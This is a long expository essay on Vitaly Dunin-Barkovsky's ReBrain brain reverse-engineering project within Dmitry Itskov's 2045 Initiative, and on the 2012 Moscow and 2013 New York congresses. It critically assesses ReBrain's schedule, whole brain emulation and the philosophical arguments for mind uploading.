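# Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky's role in the 2045 Initiative and the Global Future 2045 congresses

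## Dunin-Barkovsky's neuroscience and the founding of the 2045 Initiative

Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky is a Russian theoretical neuroscientist. In the early 2010s he led ReBrain, a project that aimed to discover how the human brain works and to build an artificial system that works the same way. Its early funding came from the 2045 Initiative, which the Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011 to move human personalities into artificial bodies by 2045. Dunin-Barkovsky spoke about ReBrain at both of the Initiative's Global Future 2045 congresses, in Moscow in February 2012 and in New York in June 2013. By then he had been modelling neural circuits for more than twenty-five years, and ReBrain grew out of that work.

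His name appears in two main spellings. "Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky" is the usual English spelling, but he signs his papers "Witali L. Dunin-Barkowski", and a search for one tends to miss results under the other.

### Models of the cerebellum and of breathing

From early on, Dunin-Barkovsky studied what large groups of neurons do together. Math-Net.Ru's *Dunin-Barkovskii, Vitalii L'vovich* lists a three-page 1986 article, "Multineuronal structures: theory and experiment", in a Soviet physics review journal. In *Cerebellum as a neuronal machine* (1991), he reported calculations and computer simulations of information processing in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps make movements smooth and accurate. The title echoes a 1967 book by John Eccles, Masao Ito and János Szentágothai that described the cerebellum's wiring.

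He stayed with the cerebellum for another decade. The bibliography site dblp lists six papers on the cerebellum from 1999 to 2002 under the name Witali L. Dunin-Barkowski, five of them with the American engineer Donald Wunsch. Over roughly the same years he worked with the physiologist John Orem on breathing. Cells in the brainstem keep the diaphragm moving without conscious effort, and there are two classic explanations of their rhythm. Certain neurons may be pacemakers that fire in bursts on their own, or the rhythm may come from a network in which two groups of neurons inhibit each other and take turns firing. In 2003 he, Orem and two colleagues published a model that had properties of both and was driven by the release of calcium inside the neurons.

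A third line of work concerned attractor networks, in which the activity of neurons settles into one of a set of stable patterns. In the best-known kind, the Hopfield network, the connection between two neurons grows stronger the more often they are active together in the patterns to be stored. Theorists use it as a model of memory because, when the network starts with a damaged version of a stored pattern, its activity moves towards the complete one. Dunin-Barkovsky and Natali Osovets published a variant in 1995, and he returned to attractors in models he published in 2016.

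By 2011 he was at the Scientific Research Institute for System Analysis of the Russian Academy of Sciences, in Moscow. The 2011 programme of AACIMP, a summer school, lists him among its neuroscience teachers and gives his affiliation as the institute's Department of Neuroinformatics. In *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York*, Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who was then the Initiative's science director, called him the head of that department.

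He had also helped to organise the field in Russia. The Russian Neural Networks Society names him as its President-Founder on its page for the *XXII International Conference "Neuroinformatics-2020"*. The society grew out of a Soviet one that scientists had formed at a conference in Pushchino in 1988, and it dates its founding to a congress on 18 April 1991. In a 2024 editorial, *About the international annual scientific and technical conference "Neuroinformatics"*, Ushakov writes that the Russian Association of Neuroinformatics organises the same conference. This is almost certainly the same society under another name.

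### Marr's theory of the cerebellum

"Reverse engineering" is an engineering term for working out the design of a device without its plans. Brette (2013), in *What is computational neuroscience*, explained the analogy: the brain is the device, evolution is the engineer, and the scientist opens it up and guesses at the mechanisms. He also saw a difficulty, which is that all scientists guess at mechanisms, and nobody says that astronomers reverse-engineer the sky. Presumably the phrase adds the idea that brains do a job, and that whoever understood how they do it could build something else to do the same job. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, includes the building step in the definition. The investigator first takes the system apart, both into functions and into physical components, and then tries to put it together again from duplicates, which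 may be computer models.

The work of David Marr, a British theorist, shows what a success might look like. Dunin-Barkovsky clearly thought highly of him, since ReBrain's home within the movement was the "David Marr Laboratory". Marr (1969), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, proposed that the cerebellum learns motor skills, and he tied the learning to particular cells. The circuit has four main parts:

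- Mossy fibres carry in information about the current situation, such as the position of the limbs.
- Granule cells, which are tiny and extremely numerous, recombine that information and pass it on along thin axons, the parallel fibres.
- Purkinje cells each receive input from a huge number of parallel fibres, and they alone carry signals out of the cerebellar cortex.
- Climbing fibres come from the inferior olive, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. Each adult Purkinje cell normally receives just one.

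Why would a cell listen to many thousands of weak inputs and a single very strong one? Marr's answer was that the strong one is the teacher. Write *x*ᵢ = 1 if parallel fibre *i* is active and 0 if it is silent, and let *w*ᵢ be the strength of its connection to the Purkinje cell. The cell responds when

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ > θ,

where θ is a threshold. The strength *w*ᵢ changes only if fibre *i* is active at about the time the climbing fibre fires. In Marr's version it goes up. While a person practises an action, the olive cell fires when a certain small movement is due, and the Purkinje cell receives that signal together with the situation in which it came. After enough repetitions the situation alone is enough to set off the Purkinje cell, and the teacher can fall silent.

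James Albus, an American engineer, published a similar theory in 1971, but in his version the climbing fibre signals a mistake, and the connections active at the time weaken rather than strengthen. Ito's laboratory later found this kind of weakening in experiments, so the theory is called the Marr-Albus-Ito theory. In both versions the Purkinje cell acts as a perceptron, an early type of artificial neuron that learns to sort patterns by adjusting the weights on its inputs. *From the perceptron to the cerebellum* (2025) treats the theory as a classic use of perceptron learning. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Decoding the Brain's Learning Machine* illustrates learning from error with a basketball player who misses a shot. Signals from the eyes and arm convey the miss, and the cerebellum adjusts aim, force and release for the next shot.

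The wiring diagram shows none of this. Ito, who had helped to draw it, later recalled a meeting before Marr's theory appeared at which he asked what else experimenters would have to find before anybody understood the diagram. Someone replied that the diagrams then available were too simple even for building a primitive radio. A diagram gives the connections but not the rule by which they change or what the change is for. Marr proposed a rule, and an engineer could run it on a chip with no Purkinje cells. Marr turned the point into a method in his book *Vision* (1982). A wiring diagram belongs to the third of the book's three levels of explanation, which OUPblog summarises as what a system computes, by what steps, and in what physical parts.

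The example is better as an illustration than as a precedent. Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues were still reviewing the theory half a century later in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (2020). Reza Shadmehr, whose work Johns Hopkins Medicine describes, says that research has fallen short of decoding how cerebellar cells predict and how they learn from mistakes. More recent recordings suggest that the cerebellum also takes part in learning from reward, which the original theory left out. The cerebellum is also an unusually favourable place to start, because its cortex repeats much the same circuit throughout.

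Schierwagen thinks that the method must fail for the brain as a whole. He argues that studying a system piece by piece requires assuming that it is "nearly decomposable", meaning that each part works more or less independently in the short run and the behaviour of the whole follows from that of the parts. But the parts of a brain evolved together and interact strongly. One function may be spread over many regions, and one region may serve several functions, so the brain may have no natural pieces to study separately. He concludes that researchers should stop assuming they can analyse and duplicate a complex cognitive system by reverse engineering.

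This is a serious objection to any plan that works through the brain one module at a time, but it is less clear that it rules out finding principles. A Hopfield network is about as far from decomposable as a system can be, since its neurons all act on one another and no single neuron holds a memory. Theorists still understand it quite well because they analyse the whole network at once. Dunin-Barkovsky had worked on such systems. It is unclear whether a similar analysis is possible for 86 billion neurons.

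For Dunin-Barkovsky's own proposals when the movement began, dblp lists a single-page conference abstract from 2011, "Data Formats in Multineuronal Systems and Brain Reverse Engineering". Someone who traces every wire in an unfamiliar computer still can't read its memory without knowing how it encodes numbers and letters. Neurons pose the same problem, since a group of cells might represent a quantity by how fast they fire, which of them fire, or when they fire. His earlier titles mention "phase-based" storage in the cerebellum, which would be a code based on timing. Together the titles suggest that he saw the neural code as the way to understand the brain's design, an inference that fits the rest of his career.

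### Reverse engineering, emulation and uploading

A theory like Marr's, if true, applies to every healthy human cerebellum, but it doesn't explain how a particular person ties a shoelace. That would require knowing the strengths of that person's own neural connections, or something equivalent. Reverse engineering therefore differs from whole brain emulation, which means reproducing one particular brain in a computer.

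Koene distinguishes simulation, which aims at a generic model, from emulation, which is specific to a case. His example is a neural implant that has to behave as one patient's tissue behaved. He says emulation needs the connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons. It also needs "system identification", or fitting a model to each small part of the brain from measurements of what that part does, as well as hardware to run the result and repeated tests to find out how much detail is enough. Max Schons, who led a recent report on brain emulation, makes a related distinction in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. He says large language models are brain simulators "in a sense", but an emulation has to replicate the architecture that produced the behaviour.

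Mind uploading adds a claim about survival. Wiley (2018), in *Transcending Biology*, separates the question of whether a working model could reproduce a person's distinct mental functions from whether it would count as preserving that person's identity, or even life. A model could do the first without doing the second. This worry also existed among people who favoured longer lives. Fight Aging!'s *An Interview With Dmitry Itskov of Russia 2045* commented that replacing the brain carelessly would be "an expensive form of suicide" that leaves a copy behind, and preferred gradually replacing neurons with artificial ones.

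Success at one of these tasks therefore needn't bring success at another. A full theory of how brains learn could yield a very capable machine that doesn't reproduce any particular person's mind. Conversely, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told the New York congress that he saw no theoretical objection to copying a mind, and Koene, reporting this, adds that copying a mind isn't the same as fully understanding it. The term "reverse engineering" obscures the difference. Koene called his New York talk "Whole Brain Emulation: Reverse Engineering A Mind", and the workshop that Wiley summarised had "Reverse Engineering the Brain" in its title although its subject was emulation and uploading.

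### Russia 2045 and the Avatar roadmap

Itskov founded the movement as Russia 2045 in February 2011. According to *The world according to Itskov*, its main goal was a new strategy for human development, built on people's emerging ability to direct their own evolution. Itskov was about thirty and owned New Media Stars, a company that ran online news outlets. In a March 2012 interview excerpted by Fight Aging!, he said that he wanted to eliminate disease and perhaps death, and that he had launched the movement with the help of Russian scientists.

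The technical programme was called Avatar. Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013) gave target years of 2020, 2025 and 2035 for its first three stages. With the starting years that the Initiative attached to them, the roadmap ran as follows:

| Stage | Aim | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| A | A robot that a person controls by thought | 2015–2020 |
| B | A living human brain that a robot body keeps alive | 2020–2025 |
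| C | An artificial brain that carries a human personality | 2030–2035 |
| D | A body resembling a hologram | by 2045 |

An early presentation by the movement placed ReBrain in the artificial brain stage, dated 2030 to 2035, though it labelled the stages differently from later versions. Itskov gave another list in the March 2012 interview. His first two steps match A and B, but the third is "reverse engineering for the brain", and in Fight Aging!'s summary the artificial replacement for the brain comes fourth. By 2013, understanding the brain had become part of stage C instead of a separate step.

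It is unclear who drew up the roadmap. Itskov named no one in his remark about Russian scientists, so the remark is not grounds for crediting Dunin-Barkovsky with the design.

The early presentation described a planned team of 21 theoretical neuroscientists for ReBrain, but it does not show how many joined. In early 2012, Itskov claimed to have hired 30 researchers in Russia and to be paying them all himself, according to a press report reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *More Background on the Russia 2045 Initiative* (2012). That figure covered work on Avatar generally. Koene confirms only that the Initiative's early funding supported the theoretical work that Dunin-Barkovsky presented in New York.

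Dunin-Barkovsky himself called the David Marr Laboratory's project a project for creating artificial intelligence. In a seminar abstract for the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, apparently from 2013, *К вопросу об обратном конструировании мозга* ("On the Reverse Engineering of the Brain"), he described two approaches to artificial general intelligence. In the first, programmers and knowledge engineers build a system as intelligent as themselves using methods they devise. In the second, which he said the laboratory was following, researchers analyse the mechanisms of the human brain in detail and reproduce them artificially.

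That is a narrower aim than stage C. A machine built on the brain's general principles would give Itskov an artificial brain, but not the personality it was supposed to carry, which emulation is meant to supply. The schedule that Dunin-Barkovsky took to Moscow in 2012 set a deadline of 2021 for a working brain model, nine years before stage C was due to begin.

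## The Moscow congress of 2012: a plan for a working brain model by 2021

Dunin-Barkovsky presented that schedule at the first Global Future 2045 congress, held in Moscow from 17 to 20 February 2012. Russia 2045 organised it with a centre for "big history" and forecasting at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Oriental Studies. More than 50 people spoke. Maria Tuchina's *Международный конгресс «Глобальное будущее 2045»* ("The International Congress 'Global Future 2045'", 2012) gives an attendance of about 1,500 over three days, while Press and Appearances' *Life extension for all* (2012) gives about 500.

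The congress extended well beyond neuroscience. Its programme, which a blog copied as *Global Future 2045 International Congress* (2012), lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a test cosmonaut, an archbishop, a Buddhist lama and a yoga master alongside the scientists. Dunin-Barkovsky's talk was called "The Russian Brain Reverse Engineering Project". According to his biography in the programme, he had directed the movement's David Marr Internet Laboratory since August 2011, so the laboratory was about six months old when he spoke.

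### The schedule

No recording or transcript of the talk has surfaced, so the main evidence for it is Tuchina's review in a Russian philosophy journal. She quotes him directly, though only for a few sentences. She may not have been a detached observer, since Институт философии РАН's *Глобальное будущее 2045* (2013), the announcement of a later conference that the movement co-organised, lists an M. Tuchina on its organising committee. That is a reason to expect a friendly tone, but hardly a reason to doubt the dates. As she quotes him, the plan was:

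- in 2013, to analyse experimental data on how the brain works;
- in 2014, to identify and describe the principles by which it works;
- by the end of 2015, to have an "adequate scheme" of the brain;
- probably no later than 2021, to assemble a full-scale working model.

He hedged the last two dates, saying that the team "hoped" to meet the first and would "probably" meet the second.

Dunin-Barkovsky relied on Alexander Galushkin for the hardware. Galushkin, a control engineer with more than 300 publications, had spoken the day before. According to Dunin-Barkovsky, Galushkin said his group would have the hardware ready by the time the scheme existed. Tuchina doesn't report Galushkin's own talk, so the promise is known only from Dunin-Barkovsky's retelling, which gives no detail about the machine.

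Four months later he described the plan in the abstract for his seminar on reverse engineering the brain. НСМИИ РАН (2012), the Academy's council on the methodology of artificial intelligence, announced the seminar for 13 June 2012, so the abstract dates from that year, not 2013. In it he expected a scheme "suitable for artificial implementation" by January 2016, the same date he gave at the congress. He did not mention 2021 there, so Tuchina's quotation is the only source for that date.

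He also wrote in the abstract that he wanted a hand-picked team to work on the problem together in a sort of extended brainstorm, and that he was recruiting 21 physicists for it. (In an early presentation, the movement had promised 21 theoretical neuroscientists.) The physicists needed to know only as much neuroscience as any educated person. He thought that understanding the brain was essentially a very hard engineering problem, that narrow specialists couldn't solve engineering problems in unexplored fields, and that all engineering was based on physics. He saw no need for professional mathematicians at this stage because the work wouldn't require fundamentally new mathematics.

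Dunin-Barkovsky's physiology teacher, Yuri Arshavsky, disagreed. He shared the mathematician Israel Gelfand's view that the mathematics for understanding the brain did not exist and would not exist for a long time. Dunin-Barkovsky replied that this was the exact opposite of his team's "creed", and that physicists had made many of the fundamental discoveries in physiology. His examples included Hodgkin and Huxley, who explained the nerve impulse, as well as Marr and Hopfield. But each of them explained one mechanism or proposed one model, and Marr had trained as a mathematician. The examples show that outsiders can contribute a great deal to neuroscience, but this is compatible with Gelfand's view.

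### Where the schedule was weakest

The plan for 2013 left no time for new experiments, so it could work only if the necessary data already existed. In 2012 neuroscientists had a complete connectome for only one animal, a worm with 302 neurons. The lack of other connectomes did not necessarily rule out the plan, since Marr had worked out his theory of the cerebellum from a wiring diagram.

The riskiest step in the plan was discovering the principles of the brain in 2014. A team can roughly estimate how long it will take to collect and sort data from the number of people it has, but nobody knows how to discover such principles by a set date. Dunin-Barkovsky allowed one year for the whole brain, although researchers were still debating Marr's account of the cerebellum after fifty years. He also set aside no time to test the principles, so the team might not have learned that one of them was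 wrong until the finished model failed to work.

The scheme due in 2015 is harder to judge because it is unclear what would have made it "adequate". Engineers building from it would need it to specify how each kind of connection changes with experience, how the parts of the brain exchange signals, and what state the whole system starts in, which is far more than a handful of correct principles.

Hardware was probably a smaller problem. Suppose that a human brain has 10¹⁴ connections, which is towards the low end of the usual estimates, and that the model stores the strength of each as a four-byte number. Then the connections need

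10¹⁴ × 4 bytes = 400 terabytes.

Sequoia, the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2012, had about 1,600 terabytes of memory. The memory requirement would grow if each connection needed more detail, which nobody could determine before the scheme existed. For the same reason, Galushkin's group could not have known what a specialised machine would have to compute. The schedule also includes no time to teach the model, although a newly assembled brain that works like a human one would presumably know about as much as a newborn.

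Each of the four steps depends on the one before. Even if each had a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time once the previous one had, the chance of a model by 2021 would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Seventy per cent seems far too high for discovering the brain's principles in a single year.

Dunin-Barkovsky's plan required finding the brain's principles before building a model. The Human Brain Project, an initiative of about 130 universities, planned to work in the opposite order. According to Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, researchers would simulate what they already knew about the brain, use the simulation to predict what they didn't know, and choose their experiments accordingly. Koene's approach at the Moscow congress was similar in that he proposed imitating the brain at the level of neurons, where scientists understand it best.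 Such a project can proceed without knowing all the principles, though it may produce a simulation that nobody understands.

The plan did not include measuring any particular person's brain, so even a model completed on schedule in 2021 would not have contained anyone's personality.

The movement treated transferring a personality as a separate task from modelling the brain. In an October 2012 abstract for НСМИИ РАН, its coordinator, Timur Shchukin, described stage C as using reverse engineering to build a computer model of the brain and psyche, and developing a way to transfer a personality to an artificial carrier. ReBrain was a plan for the first task. Its target date of 2021 was fourteen years before 2035, the date Fortune gave for artificial brains with uploaded minds. The movement may have meant to use those years to work out the transfer, but there is no sign that anyone coordinated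 the two timetables.

### The movement's case for replacing the brain

Why think that electronics could do a brain's job at all? The movement's answer came from David Dubrovsky, a philosopher at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy who by 2013 chaired the movement's scientific council. He gave the argument at the congress and expanded it in an essay, *Кибернетическое бессмертие* ("Cybernetic Immortality"). It runs roughly as follows:

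1. The same function can be realised in materials with different physical properties.
2. The same information can be carried by things with different physical properties.
3. Subjective experience consists of information processes that the brain performs.
4. Therefore, a non-biological system can in principle reproduce subjective experience.

Dubrovsky calls premise 1 the isofunctionalism of systems and associates it with Alan Turing. His example in Moscow was a false tooth, which does the same job as the original but is made of a different material. He said that in theory there is no limit to such replacements.

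Premises 1 and 2 are fairly safe, at least for many functions. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which the tooth example does little to support. Everyone agrees on what a tooth is for, and a dentist can check whether the replacement does it. Philosophers of mind dispute whether experience is a function in that sense. Someone who thinks experience depends on the biology of neurons will accept the false tooth and reject the artificial brain. The conclusion is also only about what is possible in principle, so it doesn't support 2021, 2035 or any other date.

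Dubrovsky was more careful than some of his allies. In his essay he criticised Alexander Bolonkin, who had predicted in 1998 that people would soon become immortal by copying all the information in their brains onto chips. Dubrovsky argued that a complete record of a person is not a person, just as a book containing the same information is not. He thought an artificial system would have to reproduce the brain's "Ego-system", his term for the self-organising loop of conscious and unconscious processes that maintains a person's identity. He hoped for a breakthrough on this within ten to fifteen years.

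This makes understanding the brain much more important to the project. Fight Aging!'s *Considering Cybernetic Immortality*, by contrast, argues that with good enough scanners and computers, people could copy a brain without fully understanding it. The movement could then have done without ReBrain. If Dubrovsky is right, it needed something like ReBrain as well as a theory of the self, which Dunin-Barkovsky had not promised.

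The movement also had an argument for urgency. At the congress the astrophysicist Alexander Panov said that the great transitions in the history of life and civilisation had been arriving faster and faster, with each phase about a third as long as the last. If one phase lasts *T* years, that phase and all later ones together last

*T* + *T*/3 + *T*/9 + … = 3*T*/2.

Infinitely many phases would then fit into a finite time, ending around the middle of this century by Panov's extrapolation. Since this is impossible, he concluded that the old pattern of evolution must break down, and he expected crises to pile up as it did.

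Dubrovsky drew a more radical conclusion in *Биологические корни антропологического кризиса* ("The Biological Roots of the Anthropological Crisis"). He argued that humans have inherited from animals a tendency to direct nearly all their activity at the outside world, and that with modern technology this leads to endless consumption and ecological collapse. He concluded that humanity must either alter its genome or move minds into non-biological systems. He preferred the second because he thought genetic changes could get out of control, while digital modelling was comparatively safe and would let people consume information instead of materials. Itskov took up the theme in his closing speech, saying that people could now direct their own evolution.

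This argument has several gaps. The series shows that the acceleration has to stop, but it could stop because change slows down. Panov himself spoke of a surviving humanity that keeps many mechanisms for managing crises, which sounds more like good government than artificial bodies. If biology fixed consumption so firmly, it would be hard to explain why consumption varies so much between societies. The timing is also awkward, because for the plan to avert a mid-century crisis, billions of people would have to give up their biological bodies within a few years of the roadmap's final date.

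Barry Rodrigue, the congress's American co-chair, did not share this diagnosis. He feared that faith in technology would become "an excuse for destroying the Earth". Sociostudies' *On the February 17-20, 2012, International Congress "Global Future 2045" was held* (2012) records that he put forward a manifesto calling for worldwide review and regulation of new technology.

According to Tuchina, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, said that there are only two routes to an extremely long life. On the biological route, medicine slows ageing and cures disease. On the digital route, engineers make a detailed model of a particular person's brain and run it on a computer, with backup copies. He thought the digital route likelier in the long run, and suggested that advances against ageing might keep people alive until it was ready. The Fight Aging! essay accepts that copying minds might one day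 become cheaper than curing ageing, but warns that enthusiasm for the digital route could draw support away from medicine that might save people now.

Dunin-Barkovsky made hardly any of these claims on record. Tuchina quotes him only on the schedule and the hardware. In his June abstract he gave artificial general intelligence as the aim and did not mention immortality, uploading or a crisis of civilisation. He must have accepted something like Dubrovsky's premise 1, since he proposed to reproduce the brain's mechanisms artificially, but he could have accepted it for intelligence without accepting it for consciousness.

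Speaking at the congress did not commit him to the rest either. According to Sociostudies, participants could sign Rodrigue's manifesto, a resolution on immortality by Itskov, or both, and whether Dunin-Barkovsky signed either is unknown. Still, he ran a laboratory that the movement had set up, so he almost certainly knew why his sponsor wanted a brain model.

### Voronin's criticism

The most searching Russian criticism of the movement came from Andrei Voronin, who worked at the same Institute of Philosophy as Dubrovsky. In *Время и вечность в проекте “Россия — 2045”* ("Time and Eternity in the 'Russia 2045' Project"), Voronin (2015) objects to what the movement thinks the technology would achieve and hardly discusses whether it would work.

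He begins by saying that when people call love or art eternal, they mean how much it matters to them, not how long it lasts. He argues that Russia 2045 has turned this value into a quantity of time, and that it would also disrupt a culture that rests on the succession of generations and the stages of a finite life. Dubrovsky's essay, written by October 2012, contains a partial reply. He agreed that human values depend on human biology and expected them to change with it, but he thought that minds free of pain, illness and old age would have higher values. The two men largely agree about what would happen but disagree about whether it would be a loss, and neither gives much of an argument on that point.

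Itskov answered the movement's critics in *Социокультурные аспекты дискуссий о кибернетическом субстрате* (2017), on the cultural side of the debate, without naming Voronin. He blamed much of the hostility on inertia and cultural stereotypes, and pointed out that Russian thinkers such as Nikolai Fedorov had hoped to overcome death long before computers existed. This is a fair reply to the claim that the wish for immortality is foreign to culture, but it does not address Voronin's point that living for an unlimited time is different from what people have valued under the name of eternity.

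Voronin's next objection is closer to Dunin-Barkovsky's work. He says that people acquire their social qualities by growing up among others, and that no one can isolate those qualities, model them in a laboratory and transplant them into a robot. One can grow an embryo in a test tube, he writes, but not a personality. (The journal's editor added a note that the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin, among others, took a more hopeful view of what brain science can study.)

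I think the right reply on behalf of emulation again comes from Dubrovsky, who held that the Ego-system has a "biographical" level that reflects a person's history. If so, an adult's upbringing has already shaped the brain, and anyone who copied that brain in enough detail would copy the results without having to recreate the society that produced them.

It does not help ReBrain, because a model built from general principles would have no biography to copy, and someone would have to raise it like a child.

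Voronin also says that the promised immortality would go to an avatar, a robot or a computer model, not to the person. The movement had no good reply. Dubrovsky required the artificial system to preserve a self with its own identity and history, but a copy could meet that requirement and the original would still die. *Transhumanism on a possibility of real immortality* (Gubanov and Cheremnykh, 2024) still answers critics of immortality with isofunctionalism and the independence of information from its carrier, but those principles do not settle whether the person would survive.

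## The New York congress of 2013: the progress report on ReBrain

Sixteen months after the Moscow congress, Dunin-Barkovsky reported on ReBrain at the movement's second congress, held at Lincoln Center in New York on 15 and 16 June 2013. He and Ksenia Solovyeva, a colleague from the David Marr laboratory, presented a talk titled "Current state of the Russian Project on Brain Reverse-engineering REBRAIN 2045".

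No transcript of the talk has been found, and it is unclear whether a recording survives. Volunteers transcribed talks for the congress proceedings, whose *Acknowledgements* page credits five of them by name and a sixth anonymously. The page also lists Dunin-Barkovsky among the speakers, but not Solovyeva. Koene's organisation, Carboncopies, wrote on its *Activities* page that it expected to finish the full proceedings around December 2013.

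The surviving evidence of the talk is one sentence in Koene's English review and three sentences in Russian that he and Tuchina published in two journals. Koene was the Initiative's science director and Tuchina was on the congress staff, so everything known about the talk comes from the congress's organisers.

### The progress report

Koene and Tuchina write that by June 2013 there were formulations of the main principles by which the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum process information. They don't say what the principles were or who had formulated them. They add that by 2016 the group planned to obtain a "basic set of data" for building a working prototype of an artificial human brain. Set against the Moscow schedule, this gives:

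| Schedule of February 2012 | Report of June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 2013: analyse the experimental data | Not mentioned |
| 2014: identify and describe the brain's principles | Principles formulated for the cortex and cerebellum |
| End of 2015: an "adequate scheme" of the brain | By 2016: basic data for a working prototype |
| Probably by 2021: a full-scale working model | Not mentioned |
| Hardware from Galushkin's group, ready with the scheme | Not mentioned |

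On the principles, the project looks early. The cortex and cerebellum also cover more of the brain than one might think, since they hold about 85 of its 86 billion neurons. (The rest includes the brainstem cells that control breathing, which Dunin-Barkovsky knew better than most.)

But formulating a principle is much easier than showing that the brain follows it. Marr had formulated principles for the cerebellum in 1969 and published a theory of the neocortex a year later. If the principles in the talk were of this kind, the project's milestone had already been met before the project began. For new principles, the group needed experiments that could distinguish them from the old ones, and neither review mentions any.

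Ray Kurzweil's talk at the same congress shows that formulating a theory does little to establish it. He proposed that the neocortex is a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers, each made up of about 100 neurons. That makes 30 billion neurons, but anatomists had already counted only about 16 billion in the whole cortex. The journalist Stuart Mason Dambrot notes in *The world according to Itskov* that Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George had proposed a similar theory several years earlier.

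The 2016 goal looks weaker than the one it replaced, since an engineer can build from an adequate scheme but would usually still have to work one out from data. However, "data" may have meant the specification for a design, in which case the goal had hardly changed. The date was still bold for this congress. The organisers' preliminary programme, published by The Kurzweil Library as *Global Future 2045* (2013), put brain modelling under stage C and promised predictions for the next two to three decades.

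### The laboratory and its money

Koene and Tuchina describe Dunin-Barkovsky as head of the David Marr Internet Laboratory for reverse engineering the human brain. The address in his 2012 seminar abstract shows that the laboratory's website was part of the movement's own. A few months after that seminar, Shchukin listed a "virtual laboratory" among the online services that the movement meant to build. "Internet laboratory" therefore probably meant a group of people who worked together online. There is no sign that it had premises or equipment, and it may not have needed any, since the project planned to analyse other people's data.

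There is fairly good evidence that the movement paid for the work, since both reviewers worked for it. In their Russian review, Koene and Tuchina describe ReBrain in the present tense as a project that the movement finances. But in his English review, Koene mentions only "early funding", which could mean that the money had stopped or was about to. Neither review gives an amount.

### Koene's four-part programme

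Koene presented a different way to reach stage C. His programme for whole brain emulation had four parts, and the Initiative had invited several other speakers to explain them.

One part is repeated testing to find out how much detail an emulation needs. For instance, a team could build a model without glial cells, which surround and support neurons, compare it with real tissue, and add the cells if the two behaved differently.

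Another is mapping structure. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Farm research campus, told the congress that the connections between neurons encode a person's identity. He had helped invent a machine that collects thousands of ultrathin slices of brain on a long tape for viewing under an electron microscope. According to Dambrot, he said one kind of microscope could already show preserved tissue at a resolution of about six nanometres, fine enough to see individual synapses. He left open which molecular details at each synapse must also be preserved for memory and identity to survive.

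A map shows which neurons can influence one another, but not what each neuron does with the signals it receives. Koene's third part is therefore system identification, in which researchers fit a function to recordings of the inputs and outputs of each piece of tissue.

Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California had done this for part of the hippocampus, which turns short-term memories into long-term ones. His group recorded from animals as they learned, fitted a model and put it on a chip. They then gave the animals a drug that stopped the hippocampus from forming new long-term memories, and used electrodes to route the signals through the chip instead. With the chip, the animals could form memories again. When the researchers put a code recorded from one animal into a device in another, the second animal behaved as if it had formed the memory itself.

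Berger's group did not need a general theory of memory for this, which counts in favour of Koene's approach. The transfer between animals is more encouraging for ReBrain, because it suggests that different brains share part of the code. However, the transferred memory was a simple one from a laboratory task, and transferring a personality would be far harder.

The last part is a computing platform on which to run all the fitted functions together. This would be the artificial brain itself.

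A Hopfield network shows what each approach could achieve without the other. Let *x*ᵢᵖ be +1 if neuron *i* is active in memory *p* and −1 if it is silent. The network stores its memories by setting the strength of the connection between neurons *i* and *j* to

*w*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *x*ᵢᵖ*x*ⱼᵖ.

Someone who discovers this rule, as ReBrain's researchers hoped to do for the brain, can build a network that remembers things, but the rule doesn't reveal which memories a particular network holds. Measuring every *w*ᵢⱼ, as Koene proposed, is enough to copy those memories without knowing the rule. The copy would recall everything the original had stored, but it could not learn anything new without the rule.

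Personality transfer therefore needs measurements of an individual brain, however good the theory becomes. Koene and Tuchina quote Marvin Minsky as saying that once people understand how the human brain works, they will be able to copy it in other materials. That may be true of the human brain in general, but copying a particular person's brain would also require measurements of it. Kurzweil's suggestion, which sounds like a way around scanning, would depend on individual data too. He expected the non-biological part of people to become so powerful that it would fully model the biological part, whose loss would then not matter. To do this, the non-biological part would have to learn about one person while connected to that person.

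A good theory could still save Koene a lot of measuring. Physicists have shown that a Hopfield network still works if every connection strength is rounded to plus or minus one, though it stores about a quarter fewer memories. A scan of such a network would need to record only whether each connection excites or inhibits, but nobody knew which details a scan of a real brain could safely leave out.

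Koene also made a prediction for 2018, but accounts of it differ. In his English review, he wrote that "commencing a project" to analyse and emulate the brain of the fruit fly would be feasible by then. In the longer Russian review, a project on insect nervous systems would "possibly" be carried out by 2018, and the quotation in the shorter Russian review omits "possibly". Dambrot gave 2018 as the projected date for successfully emulating the fly's brain. Koene's own English wording is surely the best guide to what he meant, and it makes by far the weakest claim.

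Although the two Russian reviews carry Koene's name, they make his forecast sound stronger than he did in English. They may have done the same to ReBrain's goal for 2016, which survives only in these reviews. Dunin-Barkovsky had hedged his dates in Moscow and could easily have hedged this one too.

### Hameroff and the level below neurons

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, told the congress that it would be a mistake to focus only on neurons as the most basic level, and that researchers needed to look inside them. With the physicist Roger Penrose, he holds that consciousness comes from quantum computations in microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. In the shorter review, Koene and Tuchina present Hameroff's view as an answer to Hayworth. The objection applies equally to ReBrain if its principles concerned neurons and the connections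 between them.

Hameroff did not object to uploading as such. He suggested moving the quantum state of the microtubules into another carrier by quantum teleportation. Dambrot explains that this would destroy the original state, because a theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state. People could therefore move to a new body but not keep backups.

The theory has little support. Dambrot, who was generally sympathetic to the congress, wrote that biologists now accepted quantum effects in photosynthesis but that quantum neurobiology had not gained the same acceptance. Dubrovsky, another speaker in New York, later argued against the theory in a two-part article, *Критический анализ теории сознания Пенроуза–Хамероффа* ("A Critical Analysis of the Penrose–Hameroff Theory of Consciousness"), writing that it had received no significant confirmation in more than twenty years. In the second part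 he based his objections on functionalism, the view of the mind that also underlay his case for replacing the brain.

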